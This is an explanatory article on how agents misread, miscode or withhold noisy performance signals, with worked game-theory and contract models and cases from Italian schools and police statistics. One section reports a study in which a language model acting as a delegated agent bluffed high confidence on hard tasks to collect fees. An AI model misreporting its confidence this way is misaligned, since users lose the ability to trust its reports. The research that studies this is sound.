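# Misreading and miscoding noisy performance signals when agents also choose effort

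## What it means to misread or miscode a performance signal

A performance signal is evidence, usually imperfect, of how well someone has worked, such as a test score, a sales figure, or the share of crimes a police force solved. Someone has to read and record that evidence before anyone can reward it, and that person often has a stake in the outcome. Economists and game theorists study what happens when the same people choose both how hard to work and what to do with the evidence. These people can pass it on as it is, mistake a bad result for a good one, record a better result than the one they saw, or leave the result out. The reward for good results encourages people to misreport as well as to work, and researchers disagree about how the incentive to misreport affects the work.

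Every spring Italian primary schools hold national tests in mathematics and Italian. Local teachers supervise the tests, grade the open questions and copy each pupil's answers onto a machine-readable sheet, after hours and without extra pay. The originals stay at the school, and only the copies go to INVALSI, the government agency that runs the tests. *In a Small Moment* (Angrist, Battistin and Vuri, 2017) found that some teachers copied dishonestly, although their pay and promotion hardly depended on the results. Now suppose that, with everything else unchanged, the ministry judges each school on its scores and pays a bonus to a teacher whose class does well.

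The teacher's effort is how well she teaches over the year. The signal is the answers her pupils then write by hand, which depend on her teaching but also on which topics came up and who had flu that week. Her reading is her judgment that an answer is right or wrong, and the mark is the bubble she then fills in on the sheet. The ministry pays for marks, and nobody there sees the handwritten answers or the teaching.

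A performance signal can be distorted when it is read or when it is recorded. Suppose the correct answer is 7 and a pupil has scrawled a 1. The teacher misreads if she takes it for a 7, perhaps because she is tired or wants it to be a 7, and she may not know which. She miscodes if she sees that it is a 1 but fills in the bubble for 7. She withholds if she sends in no mark, for instance by losing a weak pupil's sheet or listing the pupil as absent. "Misreporting" covers miscoding and withholding but not misreading, because a teacher who misreads records what she believes she saw. A penalty for lying is less likely to deter her, since she does not think she is lying.

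Misreading, miscoding and withholding signals can each be even-handed or selective. Suppose that 80 percent of classes with a hard-working teacher produce a good signal, and 40 percent of the others do. If teachers misread a tenth of all signals at random, in both directions, the shares read as good become 74 and 42 percent, which narrows the gap between the groups. If they misread a tenth of the bad signals and none of the good ones, the shares become 82 and 46 percent, so both groups look better. Selective misreading doesn't require wishful thinking. A teacher who double-checks only the answers she marked wrong will correct only the slips that count against her. Withholding has similar effects, since losing sheets at random leaves the class average about the same, while losing the weak ones raises it.

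Angrist and colleagues found that manipulated Italian classes had close to perfect scores on easy and hard questions alike, so the teachers were mostly not selective about which answers they changed. Someone who wanted a higher score with little risk would have altered only the answers to hard questions, where pupils lose most points. Angrist and colleagues explain the pattern by suggesting that teachers copied out whole answer sheets to save themselves the work of transcribing honestly. A false record is therefore not, by itself, evidence that somebody was chasing a reward.

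*Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, by the American psychologist Donald Campbell (1976), describes selective misreporting in police departments whose superiors judged them by the proportion of crimes they solved. Some officers failed to record complaints, or delayed recording them until they had solved the case, which is withholding. During President Nixon's crackdown on crime, police also moved offences into less serious categories, which is miscoding. Campbell also passed on a rumour that some remedial education programmes gave their first test in a way designed to produce low scores, so that pupils would show larger gains on the second. A low first score would have been the "good" signal there, because a signal is good if the evaluator (the person or rule that turns marks into rewards) rewards it. Campbell called this evidence predominantly anecdotal.

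### Why rewards rest on noisy signals

An evaluator who could observe effort would pay for it directly. Usually she can't, and economists call the resulting incentive problem moral hazard. In the standard setup, which Xia (2025) uses in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, a principal hires an agent to take an action that requires effort. She does not observe the action, and it affects the result only with some probability. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) contrasts this problem, which arises from what the agent does after being hired, with adverse selection, where the principal can't observe what kind of agent he was before they dealt with each other.

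*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) uses a small example to show why pay has to depend on results when effort is hidden. A mine owner employs a digger whose effort she cannot see. A good outcome brings in $2,000 and a bad one $500. On a fixed wage the digger shirks, because he earns nothing extra for digging hard, and the owner expects to make $1,000. If she pays him $100 for a good outcome instead, he digs, and her expected profit rises to about $1,433. To motivate him, she has to make him bear some of the risk of bad luck.

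Unlike the ministry, the mine owner ends up holding the gold, so a digger can't easily claim a nugget he did not find. In many jobs the evaluator never receives the true result and pays on a measure of it. Xia's model separates the true outcome from the performance measure on which the contract is based, such as an accounting system, but the noise in that measure is a fixed feature of the setting. Here, the agent, or whoever records for him, can add to the noise.

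The signal is good with probability *p* if the agent works and *q* if he does not, with *p* above *q*. Working costs him *c*. The reward gap, *R*, is how much more a good mark pays than a bad one. Turning a bad signal into a good mark costs him *k*, which includes the expected penalty, the trouble and the discomfort.

With honest marks, working raises the chance of the reward by *p* − *q*, so it adds (*p* − *q*)*R* to expected pay. Miscoding a bad signal as good adds *R*. With the earlier probabilities of 80 and 40 percent and a bonus of €1,000, working adds €400 to the teacher's expected pay, while changing a bad signal into a good mark adds €1,000 for certain. If a ministry doubles the bonus to get better teaching, it also doubles the gain from miscoding. Whether the teacher works, misreports or does both depends on how these gains compare with *c* and *k*.

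### When several people choose at once

What pays for one teacher may depend on what her colleagues do. The standard tool for such cases is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only her own. The equilibrium is symmetric if identical players all use the same strategy. A pure strategy picks one action for sure, and a mixed strategy randomises between actions. Suppose two identical teachers each report honestly or inflate their marks, and one of them can expect these payoffs:

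| | Colleague is honest | Colleague inflates |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 2 |
| Inflate | 3 | 0 |

The payoff of 0 represents an audit, which happens when both classes look suspiciously good. It is not an equilibrium for both teachers to be honest, since either could move from 2 to 3 by inflating, or for both to inflate, since either could move from 0 to 2 by stopping. There are two equilibria in pure strategies, in each of which one teacher inflates and the other doesn't. Neither is symmetric, and because the teachers are identical, nothing determines which one inflates. The only symmetric equilibrium is mixed, with each teacher inflating with probability one third. Inflating then pays 3 × 2/3 = 2 on average, the same as honesty, so neither has a reason to change. If there were no audit and the 0 became 2.5, inflating would be the better choice whatever the other teacher did, and both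 would inflate in a symmetric equilibrium in pure strategies.

### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and strategic classification

People often cite two "laws" here, and often confuse them. The first comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to use money supply targets, and each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the aggregates the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that July, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any regular pattern found in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, traces the first reference to the law to his paper *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*.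 In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Campbell, writing about the evaluation of social programmes, claimed that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, over a year before the Sydney conference, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, writes that he apparently had the idea first.

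Manheim also distinguishes Campbell's concern with people who exploit a metric from Goodhart's concern with a statistical inference that fails once the rules change. Goodhart's law can hold even when everyone records every figure correctly. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a 1997 paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, and it blurs the two concerns. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, note that the original statements were specific and that later readers have stretched Goodhart's, perhaps until its meaning is ambiguous.

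Not all of Campbell's examples involve misreporting. In Texarkana, private contractors taught struggling pupils for a fee that depended on each pupil's test gains, and they were found to be teaching the answers to questions on the final test. They did not need to alter any marks because the pupils really gave those answers, but the answers no longer showed much about what else the pupils had learned.

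Strategic classification is the branch of machine learning theory that models this kind of behaviour. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects Contestant on the basis of observable features. Contestant sees the classifier and may change his features at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 to him and rejection −1, so if he would otherwise be rejected, he changes his features exactly when some acceptable set costs less than 2 to reach. Jury wants the verdict to match what Contestant was before he changed anything, and must choose the classifier with his response in mind. In the paper's example, a school admits pupils by the number of books at home, which predicts success until parents start filling their attics with unread books. Hardt and colleagues call this gaming,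 and define it as neither dishonest nor against the rules. It differs from miscoding because the number of books is accurate. Later work contrasts gaming with improvement, where the applicant changes the quality that the feature is meant to measure, for example by reading the books.

### Four views and what divides them

One view is that misreporting drives out effort. If every teacher can turn a bad signal into a good mark with almost no effort, each collects the €1,000 whether or not she taught well, so teaching well earns her nothing extra. A second view is that an evaluator who tolerates some misreporting can raise effort, because it may protect people who worked but were unlucky. A third view, about misreading, is that an evaluator who generously reads a bad, noisy signal as bad luck may keep people working who would otherwise have given up or lost the reward that kept them going. A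 fourth view is that the evaluator should choose a scoring rule under which working, or improving, is the easiest way to a good mark, because agents will respond to whatever rule they face. For example, *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models agents who choose between manipulating, improving and doing nothing, according to how hard each option is and how well it works.

Each of these views can be correct in some settings, because each relies on assumptions that the others don't. Much of the disagreement is about four questions.

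1. Does misreporting cost more for those who performed badly? A teacher whose class just missed the bonus may need to alter two answers, and one whose class failed badly may need to alter two hundred. Suppose the first kind of teacher is always someone who worked and the second always someone who didn't. If only the near miss is cheap to fix, working secures nearly the full €1,000 against an expected €400 for idling, and the gain from working rises from €400 to almost €600. If both are equally cheap to fix, it falls to almost nothing. Technology matters in a similar way in *Performance Manipulation* (2026), a study of contests. With one assumption about how effort produces results, contestants below a cut-off type respond to the contest with more mechanical effort and no more creative effort. With another, nobody does.

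2. Does the evaluator see through it? In the career-concerns model behind *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (2026), employers see a rating, form a guess about how much effort went into it, and pay for the talent that remains. An evaluator who expects inflated marks can discount them in the same spirit. The inflation then fools nobody on average, but an honest agent looks worse than he is, so he has a reason to inflate as well. Seeing through it is also no guarantee of acting on it. Goodhart observed that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they met it, and may go easy on manipulation for that reason.

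3. Does anyone observe effort? If a head teacher can sit in on lessons, she can reward the teaching directly and rely less on marks. She can also judge whether a bad signal was bad luck, which a generous reader otherwise has to guess.

4. Do rivals' false reports make one's own more worthwhile, or less? In the table above they make it less worthwhile, since two inflated classes bring on an audit. Where colleagues compete for a fixed number of prizes, an honest teacher may fall behind as the others inflate, and the pressure can run the other way. *Strategic Classification With Externalities* (2024) models agents whose payoffs depend on one another's reports, and there the equilibrium need not be unique. Identical schools under an identical rule could therefore settle into different amounts of misreporting.

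## When a single agent works, misreports, or does both

An agent who can record a bad signal as a good one may still work, depending on how burdensome misreporting is for him. A model with one agent and two possible signals is enough to find the point at which he stops working. The model is an illustration, not a published result, though several published models share its core.

We return to the teacher with the €1,000 bonus, again with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.4. We count money in hundreds of euros, so *R* = 10, and assume that teaching well for a year costs her *c* = 2. She chooses her effort, sees the signal, and then records a mark. A bad mark pays nothing, and the misreporting cost *k* is the same whether or not she worked. Her reward doesn't depend on what other teachers do.

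It is easiest to start with the mark, because she chooses her effort knowing what she will later do with the signal. A good signal earns her *R* at no further cost. After a bad signal she can record it honestly and get 0, or miscode it and get *R* − *k*, so she miscodes if *R* exceeds *k*. A good signal is therefore worth more to her than a bad one by

*R* − max(0, *R* − *k*) = min(*R*, *k*),

the smaller of the reward gap and the misreporting cost. Working raises her chance of a good signal by *p* − *q*, so she works if

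(*p* − *q*) × min(*R*, *k*) ≥ *c*.

With these numbers, she works if the smaller of *R* and *k* is at least 5, which is *c* divided by *p* − *q*. (When two choices pay the same, suppose that she works and records honestly.) That gives four regions:

| | Smaller of *R* and *k* is at least 5 | Smaller of *R* and *k* is below 5 |
|---|---|---|
| *R* is at most *k* | Works, records honestly | Shirks, records honestly |
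| *R* exceeds *k* | Works, miscodes bad signals | Shirks, miscodes bad signals |

Suppose *k* = 6. Working and miscoding yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (10 − 6) − 2 = 6.8, and shirking and miscoding yields 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (10 − 6) = 6.4. She therefore works, and changes the mark whenever the signal is bad. If *k* falls to 4, working yields 7.2 and shirking yields 7.6, so she shirks. The lower *k* raises the payoff from shirking more than the payoff from working, because a shirker has a bad signal to change 60 percent of the time and a worker only 20 percent.

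Now suppose the ministry responds by doubling the bonus to 20. With *k* still at 4, working pays 17.2 and shirking pays 17.6. Both payoffs have risen by 10, so the difference between them is unchanged. *R* doesn't affect the comparison because she ends up with a good mark and collects the whole bonus either way. Working only lowers her average cost of miscoding, by 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, which is less than the 2 that working costs. The ministry could restore effort by raising *k* to 5 or more, perhaps with audits, by making good teaching less costly, or by finding a test that separates good teaching from bad more sharply.

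At *k* = 6 the ministry would do better to cut the bonus, because any *R* from 5 to 6 makes her work without making miscoding worthwhile. If *k* is below 5, no such *R* exists, because any bonus large enough to make her work also makes miscoding worthwhile.

Sun, in *Executive Compensation and Earnings Management Under Moral Hazard*, derived the same threshold for a manager whose firm has either high or low earnings and who pays a fixed cost to overstate them. If that cost is below *c*/(*p* − *q*), shareholders can't get both effort and truthful reports. Unlike the teacher, Sun's manager can manipulate only some of the time, and he learns whether he can after choosing his effort, so a larger reward gap can still motivate him to work. If the teacher can miscode in half of all years, at *k* = 4, a good signal is worth an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 more than a bad one, and she works.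 If she can miscode in nine years out of ten, she needs a bonus of 14 to work. Sun concludes that pay should respond more strongly to reported performance when manipulation is more likely to be possible. The claim that a larger bonus can't restore effort therefore holds only if the agent is sure of being able to misreport.

### Contracts that leave nothing to gain from lying

Economists studied costly falsification before they combined it with effort. In *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, Lacker and Weinberg (1989) considered two parties, one of whom is risk-averse and has an uncertain income that he can falsify at a cost. The best contract that gives him no reason to falsify has terms that are constant over a range of low incomes and rise by less than one for one above it. Like a bonus with *R* no larger than *k*, such a contract limits how much depends on the report.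 They also found that the best contract overall may involve some falsification, though never at the highest incomes.

In *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts* (Lauzier, 2021), an entrepreneur first chooses his effort, then sees the profit and can secretly borrow money to make it look higher. Each borrowed euro costs him 1 + *r*, where *r* is the interest rate, so he borrows if his contract pays him more than 1 + *r* for an extra euro of reported profit. Under any contract, then, what he keeps after paying for the manipulation never rises faster than 1 + *r* per euro of true profit. This is the min(*R*, *k*) rule for profits that can take any value.

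Lauzier's proof replaces a contract with one that directly pays the agent what she would keep after the cost of manipulation. With *R* = 10 and *k* = 6, the teacher keeps 10 after a good signal and 4 after a bad one, so the ministry could pay 10 for a good mark and 4 for a bad one. The teacher would then gain nothing from miscoding, and she would still get 6.8 from working and 6.4 from shirking. The ministry would pay 8.8 on average, instead of the 10 it pays when it tolerates miscoding. Lauzier shows that the same replacement works whenever the cost of manipulation is proportional to its size. If large manipulations cost disproportionately more, the best contract sometimes leaves room for manipulation, which matters for the argument that tolerated misreporting can raise effort.

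In the model of Crocker and Slemrod (2006), *The Economics of Earnings Manipulation and Managerial Compensation*, no contract based on reported earnings can give a manager the incentive both to maximise profits and to report them honestly. This result depends on assuming that the first euro of exaggeration costs almost nothing and each further euro costs more than the last. Any bonus that rises with reported earnings then makes at least a small exaggeration worthwhile. Only a flat bonus keeps the manager honest, but it leaves the shares he already owns as his only incentive to work. The teacher's *k*, by contrast, is a fixed cost, so a modest bonus can be too small to lie for. Which assumption is more realistic depends on the job and the kind of lie, since rounding up one doubtful answer is much easier than forging a whole answer sheet.

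For a given reward gap, being able to miscode never makes the teacher work harder, because min(*R*, *k*) is never larger than *R*. In *Optimal Contracting with Effort and Misreporting*, Capponi, Cvitanic and Yolcu found that an agent who can both work and misreport does more of each than he would if only one were possible. Their result is consistent with the teacher's case because they solve for the best contract along with the agent's behaviour, whereas her bonus is fixed.

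### An evaluator who allows for the miscoding

So far the ministry has paid the same for a good mark however many false ones it suspects. Suppose instead that the evaluator is rational. A signal that is certainly good is worth *V* to her, and for each mark she pays *V* times the probability that the signal behind it was good. She can't see anyone's effort or signal, but she knows *p*, *q*, *c* and *k*, and in equilibrium she correctly anticipates what agents do. She no longer sets *R*, which now depends on how the agents behave.

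Suppose that all agents work and miscode a share *m* of their bad signals. A fraction *p* of marks are then genuinely good and a fraction (1 − *p*)*m* are false, so a good mark pays

*V* × *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*).

A bad mark can only come from a bad signal, so it pays nothing. If agents miscode some bad signals and not others, they must be indifferent between the two, which means that a good mark pays exactly *k*. Setting the expression equal to *k* and solving gives

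*m* = *p*(*V* − *k*) / (*k*(1 − *p*)).

This share is 0 when *k* = *V* and reaches 1 when *k* = *Vp*. With *V* = 10, agents are honest if *k* is 10 or more and start to miscode below that. At *k* = 9, *m* is about 0.44. If nobody miscoded, a good mark would be worth 10, and an agent with a bad signal would gain 1 by faking it. As more agents fake, good marks lose value, and the gain disappears when a good mark is worth 9. The agents still work, since a good signal is worth 9 more than a bad one, and 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 is more than 2.

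At *k* = 4.5 they don't work, because working saves them at most 0.4 × 4.5 = 1.8. The evaluator expects this, so *q* replaces *p* in the formula, and *m* is about 0.81. About 89 percent of marks are good at both *k* = 9 and *k* = 4.5, but 90 percent of those good marks are genuine at *k* = 9 and only 45 percent at *k* = 4.5. An evaluator who saw only the pass rate and didn't know how easy it was to cheat could not tell a hard-working group from an idle one.

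If *k* is at or below *Vp*, which is 8 here, all working agents miscode every bad signal, so every mark is good and the evaluator pays *Vp* for it. Because nobody sends a bad mark, the rules of probability don't determine what she should believe if she sees one. The assumption here is that she takes an unexpected bad mark to reflect a bad signal and pays nothing for it. This seems reasonable, because an agent with a bad signal would save *k* by sending a bad mark, while an agent with a good signal would save nothing. If she paid 8 for it, as she would for an average worker, nobody would incur *k* to miscode a bad signal and the equilibrium would not hold.

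When *k* is between 5 and 8, every agent has a good mark, so the marks carry no information, yet everyone works. At *k* = 6, a worker nets 8 − 0.2 × 6 − 2 = 4.8 and a shirker 8 − 0.6 × 6 = 4.4. Agents work because faking is costly and those who work have to do it less often. As long as *V* is at least 5, the threshold for effort is still *k* = 5. The evaluator's scepticism changes who bears the cost of faking. With the fixed bonus, being able to miscode at *k* = 6 raised the teacher's payoff from 6 to 6.8. When the evaluator pays only for what she can infer, working agents receive 8 on average whether or not they miscode, so they bear the cost of faking themselves and would all be better off if they could commit to honesty.

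An evaluator can make these corrections only if she knows what agents stand to gain and lose by misreporting. *Deceiving Two Masters* (2019), a study of financial reporting, explains why she may not know this. Outsiders often don't know a manager's private shareholdings or career plans, so they can't tell how strongly he wants to inflate a report. They expect some inflation but can't subtract the right amount, which makes the report noisier.

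*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) gives the best-known model of this kind. A sender knows his type, a number between 0 and 1, and reports it to a receiver, who he hopes will think it is higher than it is. Lying lowers his payoff, at a rate that increases with the size of the lie. In the equilibria the paper focuses on, senders with low types each make a different exaggerated claim, so the receiver can infer their true types. Those with high types all claim to be a 1, so she can't fully separate them. She isn't systematically fooled, but nearly all senders exaggerate because she would discount a truthful claim too. Agents who face the rational evaluator are in the same position.

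The two models differ on whether honesty is possible. In the two-signal model, everyone is honest once *k* reaches *V*. Kartik shows that when types have an upper limit and the highest type has no reason to exaggerate, complete separation is impossible at any lying cost, because each type has to claim more than the one below it and the highest possible claim is reached before the highest type. Very high costs bring senders close to the truth, but as the cost approaches zero, almost everyone falls into a few groups that make highly inflated claims. Kartik's sender doesn't choose his type, though, so the model doesn't address effort.

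Lying costs can exist without audits or penalties. In an experiment by de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), senders could send free messages or burn money to be more credible. They mostly preferred free messages, and burned money only when their interests were further from the receiver's. Kartik's model fitted the data best of those the researchers compared, which suggests that people act as if lying has a cost even when the message is free.

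### Why people usually misreport upwards

The teacher never has a reason to record a good signal as bad, because she would give up *R* and get nothing for it. Sun's manager can understate earnings at no cost, but never does. In Lauzier's model, the entrepreneur can burn money to make profits look lower, but would do so only if the contract paid him more for a lower profit over some range. A financier can remove that temptation by paying at least as much for a high profit as for any lower one, so under the best contract the payment never falls as profit rises. Some managers want to look worse for a time. *Deceiving Two Masters* gives the example of a share repurchase, where the manager benefits from a low price. In such cases the manager is rewarded for the low report, so it counts as the good mark.

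Hiding a good signal from an evaluator who rewards good ones is harder to explain, but one possible reason is reputation. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) modelled a user who faces two tasks in turn. She can do each task herself, which takes effort but always succeeds, or pay a smaller fee to an AI agent that may fail. The agent privately learns whether the task is easy or hard for it, reports high or low confidence, and keeps the fee even if it fails. She doesn't know how able the agent is, or whether it is an honest type that always reports truthfully or a strategic type that reports whatever brings in the most fees. She sees its performance only if she delegates. The agent doesn't choose effort and faces no direct penalty for lying, so lost trust takes the place of *k*.

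Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either period if the report affects the agent's income. If the user expected honesty, she would attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck, so a strategic agent could bluff on a hard task without damaging its reputation. When she delegates only after high reports, the strategic agent always reports high on easy tasks and bluffs on at least some hard ones, and a better reputation leads it to bluff more. An agent that would keep her trust after a failure bluffs on every hard task. An agent that would lose her trust bluffs every time only if it cares enough about today's fee relative to tomorrow's.

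Under-reporting needs stranger conditions. It can pay only if the user takes a low report to be at least as good a sign of an easy task as a high one, so that she in effect reads the reports backwards. High reports must then be at least as common on hard tasks as on easy ones. Let *h* be the probability she gives to the agent being honest. An honest agent reports high on every easy task and on no hard one. If a strategic agent reports high on a share *a* of easy tasks and a share *b* of hard ones, the condition is

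(1 − *h*)*b* ≥ *h* + (1 − *h*)*a*, or *b* − *a* ≥ *h*/(1 − *h*).

The left side of the second inequality can't exceed 1, so *h* can't exceed one half. The meaning of the reports can therefore reverse only if the user thinks strategic agents are at least as likely as honest ones. The inequality also requires *b* to be positive, so an agent that hides easy tasks must also bluff on hard ones. If *h* is 0.3, it has to bluff on at least 43 percent of them. In the equilibria that Arghal and colleagues found, an under-reporting agent reports low on every easy task and high on some of the hard ones.

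They then gave the agent's role to a language model and told it its true chance of success, so that a false report could not be an honest misjudgment. Across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on today's fee, the model reported high confidence on 56 percent of hard tasks and 98 percent of easy ones. It almost never under-reported. Where the theory predicts a bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed on about 72 percent. In situations where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the payoffs the model stated implied that she would do so with a 68 percent chance, on average. On real multiple-choice mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances, playing the game widened the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy from about 10 to 19 percentage points. A formula played the user and only one model played the agent, so the experiment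 is better evidence about the direction of misreporting than about how common it is.

Arghal and colleagues also calculated that a user who took these reports at face value would lose 68 percent of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how the agent misreported and allowed for it, 71 percent of that loss would remain. The evaluator who pays *V* times a probability only needs to be right on average, but this user has to decide about each task separately, and she can't tell which reports are bluffs even if she knows how often the agent bluffs.

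## The case that misreporting drives out effort

In the model with two signals, the teacher works as hard as ever until *k* falls below 5, and then stops. In most jobs the choice is less stark. A teacher can prepare her lessons a little less carefully and spend the evening making her results look better. The view that misreporting drives out effort is largely about this gradual loss, and it draws on older work in economics on rewarding a measure that an agent can raise in more than one way.

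### Rewarding an imperfect measure

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) examined a dispute over paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if the test measured basic skills perfectly, because when one task is rewarded, teachers give up more pay by spending time on any other.

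The best reward depends on how much the tasks compete. Suppose an extra unit of either basic skills or thinking skills is worth 1 to the school, but no test can measure thinking skills. Each extra unit of basic skills leads the teacher to teach half a unit less of thinking skills. If she doesn't mind risk, the best reward for a unit of basic skills is 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If a unit of thinking skills is worth 2 instead, the best reward is zero, and the school should pay a flat salary. If teaching one skill makes the other easier to teach, the reward should be above 1. All this assumes that she would teach some thinking skills without extra pay, which Holmstrom and Milgrom think is realistic.

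Their starkest result concerns a contractor who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not how much care he takes, and a job done with no care is worth nothing to her. The contractor finds an hour spent on punctuality as tiring as an hour spent on care. Any bonus for punctuality then makes him put all his attention into finishing on time, so the best contract pays a fixed price. A real contractor would probably not drop all care for a small bonus, but the owner would still have reason to keep the bonus low.

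In this framework, miscoding is a task that raises the measure and produces nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention that their model covers manipulating accounting figures. They also describe a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her classes answers to statewide test questions to improve her own performance rating. They note that if manipulation wastes resources, the employer should set incentives that balance the waste against the real work.

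A simple calculation shows how much this balancing can reduce effort. Suppose a class's recorded score rises by one point for each unit of teaching or inflation, where inflation means any misreporting that raises the score. Each activity costs the teacher half the square of its amount. A unit of teaching is worth 1 to the ministry and inflation is worth nothing. The ministry has to cover the teacher's costs or she will leave.

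If the teacher can't inflate the score, the ministry should pay 1 per point, and she supplies one unit of teaching. If she can, the same bonus leads her to supply one unit of teaching and one of inflation. The teaching is worth 1, but her costs are ½ + ½ = 1, so nothing is left over. The ministry should therefore halve the bonus, and she then supplies half a unit of each. Inflating the score doesn't make teaching any harder, but effort still halves because the ministry cuts the bonus when half of what it pays for is inflation.

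Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, describe the general version. Following Baker, they measure distortion by the angle between two arrows. One arrow shows how much each activity adds to the true value, and the other shows how much it adds to the measured result. If the arrows point the same way, paying for the measured result is as good as paying for the true value. The wider the angle, the lower the best bonus in a single period. In the ministry's case the angle is 45 degrees. Similarly, in Baker's 1992 model, as Holmstrom and Milgrom describe it, a measure that tracks an agent's contribution better in some circumstances than in others leads him to work at the wrong times, so his employer gives him weaker incentives.

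Sometimes, however, stronger incentives are the better response. Kaarbøe and Olsen also considered an employee whose prospects depend partly on an informal impression of his work, and who can improve that impression by doing things of no value to the employer. A strong bonus on measured output can then be worthwhile because it draws his attention away from improving the impression, and the best bonus can rise as the impression becomes more distorted.

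### Why agents inflate even when they fool nobody

Abolishing the bonus wouldn't necessarily stop the inflation. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that a school may still take good test scores as evidence that a teacher is talented, and later give the teacher a pay rise or a better class. The standard model of such career concerns comes from Holmström (1999), *Managerial Incentive Problems*, which had circulated since 1982. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some of the mathematics and found that the results stayed qualitatively the same.

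In this model the agent has a reason to inflate the result from which an employer judges his ability. Economists call this signal jamming. A well-known application to companies is Jeremy Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989), on managers who favour the short term. A simple version has the recorded result

*z* = ability + *a* + *b* + noise,

where *a* is effort and *b* is inflation. Neither the agent nor the employer knows his ability. The employer can't see *a* or *b* either, but in equilibrium she correctly expects both, subtracts them, and attributes a share λ of any surprise in the remainder to ability. Rodina (2017), in *Information Design and Career Concerns*, gives the formula for the case where ability and noise follow normal distributions:

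λ = σ²(ability) / (σ²(ability) + σ²(noise)),

where σ² is the variance, a measure of how widely something varies. If both variances are 1, λ is 0.5, so the employer credits half of a surprisingly good result to ability and half to luck. The agent therefore earns 0.5 for each unit of effort or inflation. The employer's subtraction doesn't remove this incentive, because she subtracts the amount she expected and not the amount he chose.

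Suppose effort and inflation together cost the agent

*a*²/2 + *b*²/2 + γ*ab*,

with γ between −1 and 1. If γ is positive, each activity makes the other more costly, for example because both take up the same evenings. The agent increases each activity until one more unit of it would cost as much as it earns:

*a* + γ*b* = λ and *b* + γ*a* = λ, which gives *a* = *b* = λ/(1 + γ).

With λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, effort and inflation are both 0.33. If inflation were impossible, effort would be 0.5, so the opportunity to inflate cuts effort by a third.

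The employer expects effort and inflation to total 0.67 and subtracts that amount, so on average she pays the agent what his ability is worth. He would still lose by being honest. If he stopped inflating and raised his effort to 0.5, his result would be 0.17 lower than she expected. She would lower her estimate of his ability, and his pay, by 0.083, while he would save only 0.042 in costs. If all agents committed to honesty, they would again be better off, and here the employer would also get more effort.

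The displacement depends entirely on γ. If γ is 0, effort is 0.5 whether or not the agent can inflate, though when he can, he also does 0.5 units of wasteful inflation. If γ is −0.5, each activity makes the other easier, and effort rises to 1, twice what it would be without inflation.

### When some agents can inflate more than others

The employer could subtract the exact inflation because every agent inflated by the same amount. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models agents who differ both in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can exceed it. As the stakes rise, an agent's action reveals more about his gaming ability and less about his natural action. Showing the action to more people can have the same effect. If a ministry publishes school scores so that parents can use them,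 schools have more reason to inflate, and the ministry may learn less from the scores.

A simplified version of their argument fits into the career-concerns model. Set γ to 0, so that inflation doesn't make effort more costly, and suppose that an agent's inflation is λ times his inflation ability, which is unrelated to his real ability. The differences between agents, which the employer can't subtract, act as extra noise, and the share she credits to ability becomes

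λ = σ²(ability) / (σ²(ability) + σ²(noise) + λ²σ²(inflation ability)).

λ appears on both sides because agents inflate more when the employer trusts the result more, which makes the result less trustworthy. Suppose the three variances are 1, 1 and 4. If the employer kept λ at 0.5, the differences in inflation would add 0.25 × 4 = 1 to the variance, and the result would deserve a λ of only 0.33. If she then used 0.33, agents would inflate less and it would deserve about 0.41. Repeating these adjustments leads to a λ of about 0.385. Since effort equals λ when γ is 0, effort also falls from 0.5 to about 0.385.

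Uneven inflation weakens the incentive to work, but higher stakes still increase effort in this model. If each unit of perceived ability becomes worth twice as much to the agent, his effort rises from 0.385 to about 0.59. Without differences in inflation ability, it would double from 0.5 to 1.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, studied a similar feedback loop for a decision-maker who wants to match each agent's treatment to that agent's natural action. In their main example, the weight on the data falls from 1 to about 0.68. If all agents had the same gaming ability, the data would lose no information however much they gamed, unless a maximum score bunched the best agents together. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a competitive market would also end up at the lower weight. A bank that underweighted credit data would be at a disadvantage to its rivals.

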